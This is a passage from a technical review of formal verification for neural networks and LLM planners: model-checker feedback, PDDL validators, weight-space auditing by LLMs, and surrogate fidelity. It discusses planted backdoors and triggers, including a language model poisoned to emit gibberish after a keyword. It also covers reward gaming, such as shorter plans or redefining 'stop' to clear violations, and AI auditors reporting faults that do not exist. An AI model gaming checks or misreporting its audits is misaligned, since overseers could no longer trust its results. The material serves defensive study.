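M = log [P(y⁺ | x) / P₀(y⁺ | x)] − log [P(y⁻ | x) / P₀(y⁻ | x)].

P is a plan's probability under the model being trained, and P₀ is its probability under the original model. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. At the start, P equals P₀, so M is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred plan and halves that of the rejected one, M becomes log 4 and, with β = 1, the loss falls to 0.22.

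The loss depends on which plan won, but not on the margin or on which rules the other plan violated. Training doesn't use the model checker's counterexample, which shows exactly where the right-turn plan goes wrong. The feedback is therefore much less specific than in methods such as VESPA, which start new training episodes near the failure.

### From 60% of the rules to 90%

The share of rules that the plans satisfied rose from 60% to more than 90%. It rose on both the training tasks and the validation tasks, which were not in the training data. The same 15 rules applied to both, so this does not show whether the model would follow new rules.

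Yang and colleagues also ran automata from before and after fine-tuning in the driving simulator Carla, and checked the recorded runs against the first five rules. A larger share of runs satisfied each rule after fine-tuning. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on the hand-written models of the junctions. However, the automata controlled the car, so the test could not show whether they matched the language model's plans.

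A useless plan can also get a high count. At a traffic light, an automaton that always outputs "stop" satisfies 13 of the 15 rules (87%), well above the original model's average. It violates only the two rules that require the vehicle to move eventually when there is a green light. None of the rules requires the vehicle to complete the turn. The fine-tuned plans printed in the paper do complete their turns, but the main measure would hardly have changed if they had not.

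A less careful plan can even satisfy more of the rules than a more careful one. For a left turn, the original model's plan was to wait for the green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. Rule 12 forbids turning left without a green arrow while other cars are coming. The plan's automaton failed this rule, presumably because the arrow could turn red during the wait. The fine-tuned model's plan was to turn left whenever the arrow is green, and it satisfied every rule without checking for oncoming cars or pedestrians. No rule forbids turning left towards a pedestrian, since rule 1 requires only that the vehicle stop eventually.

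### What the translation can change

Each automaton represents one plan, not the language model that wrote it. The model may write a different plan the next time it receives the same prompt, and a proof about the first plan does not apply to the second. Anyone who needs a guarantee has to check every plan before using it, even after fine-tuning, which only makes a plan more likely to pass.

Even for a single plan, the result depends on the translation. The last step of the right-turn plan was originally to turn if it was safe, but the rewritten version changed the condition to there being no pedestrian. A driver who followed the original words would not turn in front of an approaching car, so the violation of rule 5 arguably came from the translation. Yang and colleagues presented the violation as an edge case that human inspection would be unlikely to catch, but it looks like a spurious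 counterexample to the original plan.

The paper's appendix has a clearer mismatch in its code for the same plan. The plan refers to a car from the left, but the code tests for a car from the right and never tests for pedestrians. A checker would find faults in this code that the plan does not have.

During training, these errors affect which plans the model learns to prefer. A plan can get a higher count because it is safer, because its wording translates more accurately, or because a mistranslation hides a fault. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the rewriting step can introduce mistakes, and they wanted the model to learn to write steps that fit the vocabulary, which is reasonable if the automaton will control the vehicle. But it means the rise from 60% to 90% combines better driving plans with better translation, and the experiments do not separate the two. The researchers could have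 estimated each contribution by having people translate a sample of plans from before and after fine-tuning.

Newer models translate much better, though not perfectly. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate written plans into code for NuSMV, the model checker that Yang's group used, and write the goal in temporal logic. NuSMV checked whether each plan was valid. With GPT-5, 6.87% of the translations were unusable and the results for the rest were 95.89% accurate. With GPT-4o, 34.61% were unusable and accuracy was 52.06%.

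But GPT-5 was 99.59% accurate when the researchers asked it directly whether the plan was valid. On this fairly simple test, the translation introduced more errors than the formal check removed. Ramani and colleagues also found that some of GPT-5's translations passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. Such errors are especially harmful in training, because a plan that passes for the wrong reason still counts as a good example.

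### Revising the prompt instead of the weights

*LAD-VF* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of feedback to revise a language model's prompts rather than fine-tune its weights. The loss is the share of rules that a plan violates, so a plan that breaks 3 of 15 rules has a loss of 0.2. A language model receives this result as text, criticises the prompts that led to the plan, and suggests changes. Another call to a language model rewrites the prompts, and the cycle repeats. An engineer can read the revised prompts to see what has changed.

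In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote plans for a wheeled robot as NuSMV code. After ten revisions, plans for test tasks satisfied 86.0% of the rules on average, compared with 97.8% for the earlier fine-tuning method. Adding a few hand-written example plans to the revised prompts raised the average to 95.0%. The paper gives the number of rules as 15, but its comparison of settings lists three as the default and reports the same 86.0% for three rules. With ten rules, the share of rules satisfied rose from 36.5% to only 71.0%. The main result therefore probably describes a much easier problem than the one in the 2023 paper.

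In another baseline, GPT-4o received the task and the rules with no further help, and its plans satisfied only 1.3% of the rules on test tasks. This suggests that most of the code was unusable, since even a robot that never moved should satisfy many safety rules. Some of the improvement from revising prompts may therefore have come from teaching the model to write valid code.

The revised prompts seemed to transfer to other robots better than the fine-tuned weights did. Both methods scored 90% on the original robot. On an indoor delivery robot, the revised prompts scored 88% and the fine-tuned model 63%, and on a robot arm they scored 85% and 75%. But the paper lists only two rules for the indoor robot and one for the arm, with 20 tasks for each robot. If the researchers checked one plan per task, the difference on the arm is two plans.

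In *VASO*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) moved the revisions to reusable "skills", such as driving around an obstacle. Each skill contains a template for writing plans, its own rule, and code that defines terms such as "stop" and "person observed" for the model checker. When a plan fails, a language model revises the skill. Plans from the revised skills reached 97.2% compliance with fewer than 100 training samples, while LAD-VF levelled off near 85% in a direct comparison. The researchers also measured whether the robots completed their tasks, which guards against rewarding a robot for standing still. On new prompts for four of the skills, safety scores ranged from 92% to 100% and task completion from 80% to 96%.

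The definitions are a weak point because a language model writes them and the revision step can change them along with the rest of the skill. Suppose a robot slows to a crawl near a person but does not stop. A revision could remove the violation by making the robot stop, or by redefining "stop" to include crawling. *VASO* acknowledges that errors in the definitions can invalidate its guarantees. Scores were about the same with definitions written by people, which is reassuring but does not show that the two sets would give the same verdicts on the same plans.

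### Training on a verifier's verdicts

Other recent work still changes the weights. In *RepV*, Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on 400 model-checked plans to estimate whether a language model's judgement of a plan was correct. They used these estimates to select training examples and to rank pairs of plans for DPO. On 160 test samples from four kinds of robot or simulator, compliance was 10% to 20% higher than with other ways of fine-tuning, including one that used the same number of examples but selected them by the language model's own confidence. This last comparison, which the 2023 paper lacked, suggests that information from the model checker improves the training data. However, the estimates are not proofs, and they were wrong in up to a tenth of cases on unfamiliar robots.

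*SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoid translating the plan by training models to write it as a sequence of formal actions. Both use PDDL, a language for planning problems that specifies what must be true before each action and what the action changes. A validator can replay such a plan step by step without interpreting prose. The tasks included stacking blocks and tightening nuts, with safety constraints such as tightening one nut before another.

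Both projects first trained the models to imitate plans that the validator had approved, then used reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model writes several plans for a problem, the validator gives each a reward, and training makes the plans with above-average rewards more likely. In *SLoSa*, the reward is −1 for an unreadable plan, −0.9 to −0.7 for one with an impossible action, −0.6 to −0.4 for one that breaks a safety constraint, −0.3 to −0.1 for a safe plan that misses the goal, and 1 for a successful plan. Within each range, the reward depends on how close the plan came to the goal.

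A model can exploit rewards for partial progress. Fan and colleagues rewarded some failed plans for how many steps they completed before the first violation, divided by the length of a known solution. If they had divided by the length of the plan itself, the model could have raised its reward by writing shorter plans.

The table shows the percentage of test problems solved. The two projects used different problems, so their figures are not directly comparable.

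| Project and model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGen-LLM, Llama-8B | 0 | 72.0 | 85.5 |
| SafeGen-LLM, Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 87.0 | 95.5 |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 59.0 | 70.5 |
| SLoSa, Llama-8B | 0 | 62.0 | 74.0 |
| SLoSa, Qwen3-14B | 0 | 67.0 | 76.0 |

Imitation produced most of the improvement, partly because the untrained models often failed to use the required format. Training with the validator's rewards added another 8.5 to 13.5 points. In *SLoSa*, this second gain came mainly from fewer impossible actions, since at most 1% of plans broke safety constraints after imitation.

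That low rate seems to result from how the researchers chose the training problems. They kept a safety constraint only if it ruled out the plan an ordinary planner had found for the problem and left a safe alternative. To test this choice, they trained three versions of Qwen3-4B by imitation alone. The model benefited greatly from examples with constraints. Among plans that reached the goal, 80% violated a constraint when the training problems had none, compared with 5.4% when half the problems had a constraint that changed the plan and 0.8% when all of them did. The last two figures correspond to about six plans and one plan, so the difference between them is uncertain.

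These results cover only what PDDL describes. When SLoSa tested its planner on a real robot arm, the validator accepted 19 of 30 plans, but the arm completed only 14. The other five accepted plans failed because the arm placed blocks imprecisely or could not reach the top of the stack.

In the robot-arm test, a model that processes images and text also had to translate photographs and a written safety requirement into a PDDL problem before planning could begin. If it misstates the requirement, the validator will approve plans that satisfy the wrong one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and reported that only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning on one benchmark. They rated most of the field's main findings as very uncertain, because each rests on one or two studies.

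One response is to train the translator too. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) applies DPO to the model that turns text into PDDL, using a planner's results to judge which translation is better. The planner can reject a problem that has no solution, but it may miss an omitted safety requirement, because the omission usually makes the problem easier to solve. The method therefore also compares the resulting plans with reference solutions, which people can supply for training problems but not for each new request.

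## Failure conditions read from a network's weights

Most of the methods so far run a network many times to find where it fails. Learning each rule from simulated failures, for example, took hundreds of rendered scenes. In November 2026, several groups tested whether a language model can find a network's faults just by reading its weights.

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text. Their term "weight-space programming" means reading, editing or writing weights without gradient-based training. In one experiment, a network that controlled a simulated car had failed every attempt to get over a ramp. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's 171,664 weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

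Astra was also asked to improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model that often repeats itself until it runs out of space. This time Astra could run code and try the model on practice problems. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, which raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that the edit removed an obstacle and added no mathematical ability.

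A successful edit is also weak evidence for the diagnosis behind it. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the Qwen experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and got a similar gain, from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. But Astra had removed an internal signal that it had diagnosed as the cause of the loops, while Claude adjusted the model's output. Rescaling one final layer, which mainly makes the output more random, was enough to reach about 21%. Testing a diagnosis properly requires networks whose faults the researchers already know.

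### A protocol with a hidden rule

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks with planted faults. The networks screen requests for radiotherapy of the head and neck. From eight numbers, each network decides whether a request can go to automated planning or needs a physicist and a physician, which the protocol calls escalation. A request must be escalated if, and only if, at least one of four rules applies:

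- **Cap:** the dose that the target must receive is higher than the maximum allowed there.
- **Mandible:** the target overlaps the jawbone so much that the jawbone's dose limit cannot hold.
- **Cord:** the dose limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy allows.
- **Missing structure:** the request sets a goal for a structure that is not in the patient's file.

The mandible rule takes some arithmetic. At most 5% of the target may receive less than the required dose, so the volume of jawbone that must receive the full dose is

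forced volume = jawbone inside the target − 0.05 × target volume.

The rule applies if the forced volume exceeds 0.1 cubic centimetres and the required dose is above the jawbone's limit. Suppose a target of 150 cubic centimetres contains 15.3 cubic centimetres of jawbone. The forced volume is then 15.3 − 7.5 = 7.8 cubic centimetres. If the target needs 66.5 gray (the unit of absorbed dose) and the jawbone's limit is 53.1 gray, no plan can satisfy the request.

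Nusrat and Nusrat hid the mandible rule from networks by arranging the training data so that every request that broke it also broke the cap rule. A network that checked only the cap could label all of these requests correctly and would pass any test drawn from the same data. The networks trained this way missed every request that broke only the mandible rule.

The researchers hid each of the other three rules in a similar way. A fifth flaw shifted a threshold, so the network escalated only when the cord limit was more than 3 gray too low. The sixth was a hidden trigger in which the training labels assigned requests with a missing structure to automated planning if the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The main test used three networks with each flaw and three with none. Each had 433 parameters (weights and biases), and a few others had up to 4,801.

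### Testing the stated conditions

Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and one network's weights, with no data and no means of running code. It had to state whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation as a logical condition on the inputs, and propose the smallest set of weight changes that would correct it. For the hidden mandible rule, a correct condition amounts to this:

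```
IF   forced volume > 0.1
AND  required dose > jawbone limit
AND  no other rule applies
THEN network: plan     protocol: escalate
```

The researchers tested this failure rule by running the network on about 420,000 synthetic requests, most of them drawn uniformly from the permitted input ranges, and selecting those that satisfied the rule's condition. The stricter of two criteria required at least 100 matching requests, with the network erring as described on at least 80% of them. The looser criterion required an error rate of at least 30%, and at least 20 times the rate elsewhere. To count as a detection, the verified conditions also had to cover at least half of the network's failures in the planted region, so the test required a minimum recall as well as a minimum precision.

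Opus named the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 12 with a hidden rule and all three with a shifted threshold. One of those 15 met only the looser criterion, because the network failed on just 54% of the requests in the planted region.

The answers depended on the weights. Given only the protocol, Opus guessed in all three attempts that the mandible rule was the most likely to fail, but it predicted that the failure would cause too many escalations rather than too few. With the weights, it got the direction right and also identified the hidden rule in all nine networks where that was one of the other three rules.

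The shifted threshold shows what reading the weights can involve. A unit in the first layer that compares the lowest achievable cord dose with the requested limit has the output

max(0, w × (achievable dose − limit)/10 + b),

where w is a weight, b is a bias, and the 10 comes from the scaling of the inputs. The unit switches on when the difference exceeds −10b/w. With w = 2 and b = −0.5, for example, it does nothing until the limit is 2.5 gray too low. Opus calculated these points and reported a shift of about 3 gray in all three networks. Its repairs changed only the biases of one to three units.

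### Healthy networks and hidden triggers

Opus was much less reliable when a network had no planted flaw. The researchers gave it five such networks, each of which made at most seven errors on the test requests. Opus cleared two of them. It reached no verdict on another two within its time and output limits, so the researchers asked for an immediate answer, and it tentatively cleared one and reported a false fault in the other. It never reached a verdict on the fifth.

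Part of the reason is probably that finding one faulty region is enough to show that a network is faulty, while showing that it is healthy requires ruling out faults everywhere. The comparison is also not entirely fair, because an automatic safety filter interrupted five of the eight audits of healthy networks but only one of the 23 audits of networks with a hidden rule or a shifted threshold.

Opus found the hidden trigger in one of three networks. It judged another network to be sound and, when forced to answer, blamed the mandible rule in the third. Across all the audits, including some by other Claude models and some without access to the weights, four of 49 stated conditions were false. In all four, the auditor blamed the mandible rule, which was also Opus's first guess when it saw only the protocol. A false condition may therefore look plausible to someone who knows the protocol well.

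Finding one fault also doesn't rule out others. In a pilot study, four networks with a hidden mandible rule had an accidental second fault. Of the requests whose only problem was a missing structure, they sent about a quarter to automated planning. Opus reported the mandible fault in all four networks but missed the second one.

Triggers are also hard to find in language models. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, asked Astra which of two small language models had been poisoned to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra chose correctly in 10 of 10 runs when the poisoning lasted throughout training and in 7 of 10 when it happened only at the end, but it never identified the keyword.

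### Simpler checks

A network that ignores a rule usually has weak connections from the inputs that only that rule uses. Nusrat and Nusrat measured the size of each input's first-layer weights and picked the rule with the weakest inputs. This statistic identified the hidden rule in all 20 networks that had one, including the pilot and larger networks. It missed the shifted thresholds, but a script that calculated the switch-on points found all three. Neither statistic found the triggers. The researchers chose both statistics knowing which flaws to look for, whereas Opus had to choose its own checks.

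Opus also did well without the weights when it could send requests to the network. With at most 150 requests, it found the hidden rules and the shifted threshold in the five networks it tested, one for each flaw. This took two to three minutes per network, while reading the weights often took tens of minutes. It found one of the three triggers, though only because the researchers had sampled the trigger's range densely when they checked its answer.

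The fastest check was to write the protocol as code and compare its decisions with each network's. The comparison took 0.4 seconds for all 21 networks and separated every flawed one from the healthy ones. A complete verifier could also prove that a network of this size follows the protocol.

Later experiments also suggest that access to the weights matters less than the ability to compute. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) found that, in simulated medical data, Astra read networks with 353 weights reliably without tools but struggled at 3,457. With a calculator, it succeeded on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well when it could see only the networks' predictions.

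In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026), the same researchers then planted flaws in models trained on data from real stroke patients. Using queries alone, Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. However, 60% of the problems it reported that a program could check failed a predefined test. Most of these were real irregularities too small to count, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A purpose-built script found the flaw in all 24 models.

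### Small edits and fine-tuning

Opus's edits removed all 16 faults it had found in the main test. The researchers compared these edits with fine-tuning on 200,000 requests labelled according to the protocol. They ran fine-tuning five times per network, both at a constant learning rate and with the gradually falling rate used in the original training. They counted a network as repaired if it erred on at most 5% of the requests in the planted region.

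| | Edits by Opus | Fine-tuning, constant rate | Fine-tuning, falling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed networks repaired | 16 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Parameters changed, of 433 | 1 to 53 (median 3) | 378 to 431 | 432 or 433 |
| Correct decisions made wrong | 0 in 14 repairs, 2 and 18 in the others | 0 to 2,538 (median 32) | 0 to 114 (median 3) |
| Computing time per run | not comparable | 0.6 seconds | about 3 seconds |

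The main advantage of the edits is that a physicist can read and check a change to three parameters. But a small change to the weights can have a large effect on decisions. After the false diagnosis of the trigger network, Opus changed one parameter and made 1,181 correct decisions wrong. Its two-parameter edit to a healthy network made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Fine-tuning with the falling learning rate changed nearly every parameter but typically made only three correct decisions wrong.

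Some edits also used weights as large as 20 million. Two of the three mandible repairs failed when the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save time and memory. Their output became undefined, so every request went to automated planning, including those that needed escalation.

Knowing the broken rule may matter more than skill at editing. A short script, given the rule's name, repaired all 18 networks by writing a detector for the rule into little-used units. It spoiled more decisions than Opus did, up to 5,074, but only in six networks. Random edits matching Opus's in number and size left an average error of 51% in the planted region.

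Comparisons on other networks give mixed results. Liu and Yang's network underestimated one group's risk of death by 1.6 on a logarithmic scale. Astra's edits, made with a calculator, raised the group's estimate by about 1.5. Fine-tuning raised it by 1.2 but changed other patients' estimates less. A script matched Astra's correction and also changed other patients' estimates less than Astra's edits did.

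For language models, *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) reports that edits by frontier models can be as accurate as fine-tuning on the same examples, but do worse when the wording changes. On the repair tasks in *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), no AI agent came close to matching a gradient-based fix for a language model.

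### The missing retraining experiment

Nusrat and Nusrat's comparison shows that both methods can repair these networks. It does not test whether a diagnosis improves retraining, because the condition that Opus wrote played no part in choosing the fine-tuning data. That data already included thousands of correctly labelled examples of the fault. About 3.7% of the pilot's uniformly drawn test requests broke only the mandible rule. At that rate, the uniform portion of the fine-tuning set contained roughly 5,000 such requests, and the set also included others that the researchers had generated to break this rule.

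A proper test would limit the number of new labels, as if a physicist had to supply each one. With a budget of 200 requests, the researchers could fine-tune copies of each flawed network on different selections:

1. 100 requests that satisfy Opus's condition and 100 drawn at random.
2. 200 requests drawn at random.
3. 100 requests that satisfy a condition guessed from the protocol alone, and 100 drawn at random.
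4. 100 requests that satisfy a condition found by querying the network, and 100 drawn at random.

Each copy would get the same number of training steps, with several random seeds, and the researchers would measure its errors on separate requests inside and outside the planted region. For the hidden mandible rule, the first selection would contain about 100 useful examples and the second only about seven. If the first selection did no better than the second, the diagnosis would have no value for retraining. If it beat the second but not the fourth, the diagnosis would be useful, but reading the weights would be unnecessary.

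The experiment would need some care with the old training data, which engineers often mix in so that a network keeps its existing abilities. When a rule was hidden, the old labels were correct but uninformative. For the shifted threshold and the trigger, the old labels were wrong, so training on them again would restore the fault. The stated condition could also help identify which old examples to relabel or remove.

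Targeted data should help most with rare faults, such as the trigger. At most 0.25% of uniformly drawn requests fall within the trigger's range, so a random sample of 200 would often contain no such requests. Unfortunately, the trigger is also the flaw that Opus usually missed.

The test should therefore also include the false diagnoses. A false condition would lead the physicist to make the wrong requests, but the labels would still be correct, so the main harm might be wasted effort. If so, retraining would be safer than direct editing when the diagnosis is uncertain, even though it changes far more of the network.

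## Whether faults and fixes carry over between surrogate and network

A wrong diagnosis, or a fault wrongly inferred from a surrogate, does little harm if someone tests it on the network before acting on it. A surrogate can mislead in four ways. A violation may occur in the surrogate but not in the network, which is a spurious fault, or in the network but not in the surrogate, which is a missed fault. Retraining may remove a fault from the next surrogate but leave much of it in the network. Retraining also changes the network's outputs on other inputs, so a surrogate extracted beforehand becomes less reliable by an unknown amount.

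### How 99% agreement can hide different failures

Suppose someone runs a network and its surrogate on 100,000 inputs and checks both against the specification.

| | Surrogate fails | Surrogate succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network fails | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Network succeeds | 200 | 99,600 | 99,800 |
| Total | 250 | 99,750 | 100,000 |

Of the surrogate's 250 faults, 200 (80%) are spurious. Of the network's 200 failures, 150 (75%) are absent from the surrogate. The two could still agree on all but these 350 inputs, which would give a fidelity of 99.65%. If they also gave different but equally acceptable outputs on another 650 inputs, fidelity would be 99%.

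To see how much fidelity guarantees in general, let a be the share of inputs on which the network fails, b the share on which the surrogate fails, and c the share on which both do. The two disagree whenever exactly one of them fails, so the share of disagreements d is at least a + b − 2c. Rearranging gives

c ≥ (a + b − d)/2.

With a = 0.2% and b = 0.25%, fidelity has to exceed 99.55% to guarantee that the surrogate and the network share any failures, and it has to reach 99.8% to guarantee that at least half of the surrogate's faults are real. TREPAN's best tree reached 95.9%. The required fidelity also rises as failures become rarer, which is a problem because a network that someone wants to deploy probably fails rarely.

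This is a worst case. A surrogate learns from the network's outputs, so its failures usually overlap with the network's more than the formula requires. But someone has to measure the overlap, because it can't be worked out from the fidelity figure. Measuring the spurious share takes only 250 runs of the network. Measuring the missed share requires a sample of network failures found without the surrogate. At one failure per 500 random inputs, collecting 100 failures takes about 50,000 runs.

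Even the poor surrogate in this example would be useful for finding faults. One in five of the faults it predicts is real, whereas one in 500 random inputs causes a failure, so testing its predictions finds failures at 100 times the rate of random testing. The 150 failures it misses are a bigger problem for retraining, because this search would not add them to the training data.

Surrogates also tend to miss faults that come from irregular behaviour, because they are simpler than their networks and smooth such behaviour over, as the automata of Omlin and Giles did. Eshbaugh's housing data contain a milder case. Among the tenth of homes with the highest incomes, which the training data left out, the linear formula was as faithful to the network as in the middle range, with an R² of about 0.65 in both. But the network's root-mean-square error rose from 0.52 in the middle range to 0.93 there,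 while the formula's rose only from 0.72 to 0.84. Someone who used the formula to estimate the network's errors on these homes would have underestimated them, and could not have seen this from the fidelity figure.

### Disagreements over a whole run

Fidelity measures agreement on single decisions, but a policy makes many in a row, and one different action can change the rest of the run. Suppose a network and its surrogate start in the same state and meet the same random events. Let e_t be the probability that the surrogate would choose a different action at step t of a run controlled by the network. Let e be the average of e_t over the T steps of the run.

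As long as the two have chosen the same actions, they are in the same state, and that state lies on the network's own run. The probability that they part for the first time at step t is therefore at most e_t. Adding up the steps gives

probability that the runs diverge ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T = Te.

If the runs do not diverge, either both violate the specification or neither does. The failure probabilities of the network and the surrogate therefore differ by at most Te.

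The braking network makes ten decisions a second, so a 20-second approach has 200 steps. If the surrogate disagrees with the network on 0.1% of decisions, their failure probabilities could differ by up to 20 percentage points. Keeping the difference to at most one point would require a fidelity of 99.995%.

The bound holds only if e is measured on the network's own runs, not on random inputs or another policy's runs. It also assumes the worst case, in which every disagreement falls in a different run and turns a success into a failure. Many disagreements are harmless, and training the tree with weights like VIPER's makes harmful ones less common.

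### A verified model of a drone team

The bound does not help in a recent attempt to verify networks through decision trees. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, trained networks for five simulated drones that exchange messages and must capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. They extracted a tree for each drone and translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. The trees had about 1,800 internal nodes each and agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions. That level of agreement required 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, and agreement was only 78.2% with the drones' raw observations.

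Episodes last up to 200 steps, so the bound is 200 × 0.021 = 4.2. As Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, this is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Their formula also leaves out the number of drones. Any of the five trees could be the first to depart from its network, so including them all would raise the bound to 21. Even a tighter bound would be high if disagreements occurred independently, because a single tree would then depart from its network at least once in about 98.6% of full-length episodes.

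They therefore simulated the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with the model checker's.

| Requirement | Tree model | Networks, simulated | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| A drone leaves the area | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 |
| Drones keep the minimum distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 |
| Drones capture at least one target | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 |
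| Drones capture all targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 |
| Drones make a coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 |

For the three safety requirements in the first rows, the difference is at most 0.6 points. Farooq and Iqbal say these differences are within the 95% confidence intervals, but each is larger than the interval printed beside it, which is ±0.29 for the minimum distance. The tree model is therefore measurably inaccurate, though it errs on the cautious side in all six rows. One likely reason is that the model adds some randomness to the trees' decisions. Without that randomness, its collision rate falls to 0.25%.

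The simulation is good evidence that these networks collide in about 0.2% of episodes, well below the limit of 1%. The networks collided about 20 times in 10,000 runs, and this evidence does not depend on the trees. The trees contribute more to two other safety requirements in the specification, which limit deadlocks and require the drones to stay in contact. There was no simulation for these, so the tree model is the only evidence.

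The comparison also covers only collision rates. A model that collides in 0.3% of episodes and networks that collide in 0.2% could have no collisions in common, just as the network and surrogate in the earlier example shared only 50 failures. The researchers could have checked for overlap by starting the networks from the situations that led the model to collide. Anyone who wanted to retrain the networks on the model's collisions would need to know the overlap, though it matters little for certifying a collision rate.

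Farooq and Iqbal argue that safety carries over well because only 7% of the disagreements occur when a drone is within two cells of another. Whether this figure supports their claim depends on how common such situations are, which the paper doesn't report. If 1% of all decisions are made that close to another drone, the trees disagree with the networks on nearly 15% of those decisions.

Farooq and Iqbal's arithmetic for larger teams is also wrong in one place. The model checker examines the drones in pairs and models the others from recorded behaviour, which can introduce an error of up to 0.08 points per pair. They say this leaves the total for a team of seven well below the 1% limit, but the error across its 21 pairs could reach 1.68 points, which exceeds the limit by itself. The results also assume that the drones start in random positions, and they warn that clustered starts could be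 less safe.

### Returning spurious counterexamples to the extraction

A spurious counterexample shows exactly where the surrogate is wrong, so it can be used to correct the surrogate. For example, the braking automaton from the first section releases the brake too early on the run "near, near, clear". If the network also releases the brake on this run, the fault is real. If the network is still braking, the automaton needs another state between "braking" and "cruise" in which the brake stays on, and the next search starts from the corrected automaton.

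Weiss and colleagues built this kind of correction into the extraction itself. Their method maintains two rough models of the network, the automaton that L\* produces and a map that divides the network's internal states into regions. The map starts with one region. Whenever the two models give different results for a string, the method runs the string through the network. If the automaton was wrong, the method returns the string to L\* as a correction. If the map was wrong, it splits one of the map's regions in two.

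They tried this on a network that recognised balanced brackets among ordinary letters and classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings correctly. Each correction let the automaton handle one more level of nesting, and within about a minute it reached eight levels and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. Near the end, the method found an unbalanced string that the network wrongly accepted. When they replaced the map with random test strings, the automaton reached only two levels in 400 seconds, and they found no such error.

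The corrections stop when the two models agree with each other, even if neither agrees with the network. In one of 54 experiments on other languages, the method stopped at a two-state automaton that matched its network poorly. Weiss and colleagues suggest starting with a finer map when this happens.

It takes less work to leave the surrogate unchanged and bar the search from returning to the spurious counterexample. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, do this with a neural network that stands in for a physical system such as a vehicle. They run each counterexample on the real system (in practice, a detailed simulation) and, if it is spurious, add a constraint that excludes it. The surrogate remains wrong about similar inputs, so the search may find another spurious counterexample nearby. They also chose among candidate surrogates by how often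 each led to a real violation, rather than by how accurately it predicted the system. That is arguably a better criterion than accuracy for someone who wants failures to retrain on.

### Searching for violations during extraction

An automaton that imitates the network everywhere contains much that has nothing to do with the specification. Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models*, saved this effort by checking the specification after every step of the extraction. The network here accepts or rejects strings, and the specification is an automaton that defines which strings it may accept. Their procedure, property-directed verification, works as follows:

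1. L\* proposes an automaton that fits all the network's answers so far.
2. A model checker looks for a string that the automaton accepts and the specification forbids.
3. If there is one, the procedure runs it through the network. If the network accepts it too, the fault is real and the search ends. If not, the string goes to L\* as a correction, and the procedure returns to step 1.
4. If there is none, the procedure draws random strings to test whether the network accepts anything that the automaton rejects. Any such string also goes to L\*. If the test finds nothing, the procedure reports that the network satisfies the specification, with a statistical guarantee.

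The researchers trained 30 networks to imitate random automata and wrote 138 specifications for them. They compared their procedure with two simpler ones, one that tests the network on random strings and one that extracts a complete automaton before checking it. The time limit was ten minutes per specification.

| Method | Specifications with a fault found | Average time | Average length of counterexample | Average number of network queries |
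|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract, then check | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Checking during extraction was clearly better than checking afterwards. It found more than three times as many faults with less than a hundredth of the queries, and its final automata averaged 26 states instead of 319.

Random testing, which uses no surrogate, found faults for 13 more specifications than the property-directed procedure, so the procedure missed at least that many. Random testing probably did so well because the networks were fairly inaccurate, since the researchers accepted any network with more than 95% accuracy on its training data. In contrast, the email network of Weiss and colleagues had a perfect score, and random testing found no errors in it. The surrogate's main advantages over random testing were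 speed and counterexamples a tenth as long, which are easier for people to understand.

The automaton can also help choose the test strings in step 4. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, strings generated from the current automaton revealed 109 faults, uniformly random strings revealed 94, and a search guided by the network's confidence revealed 30.

### Faulty flows

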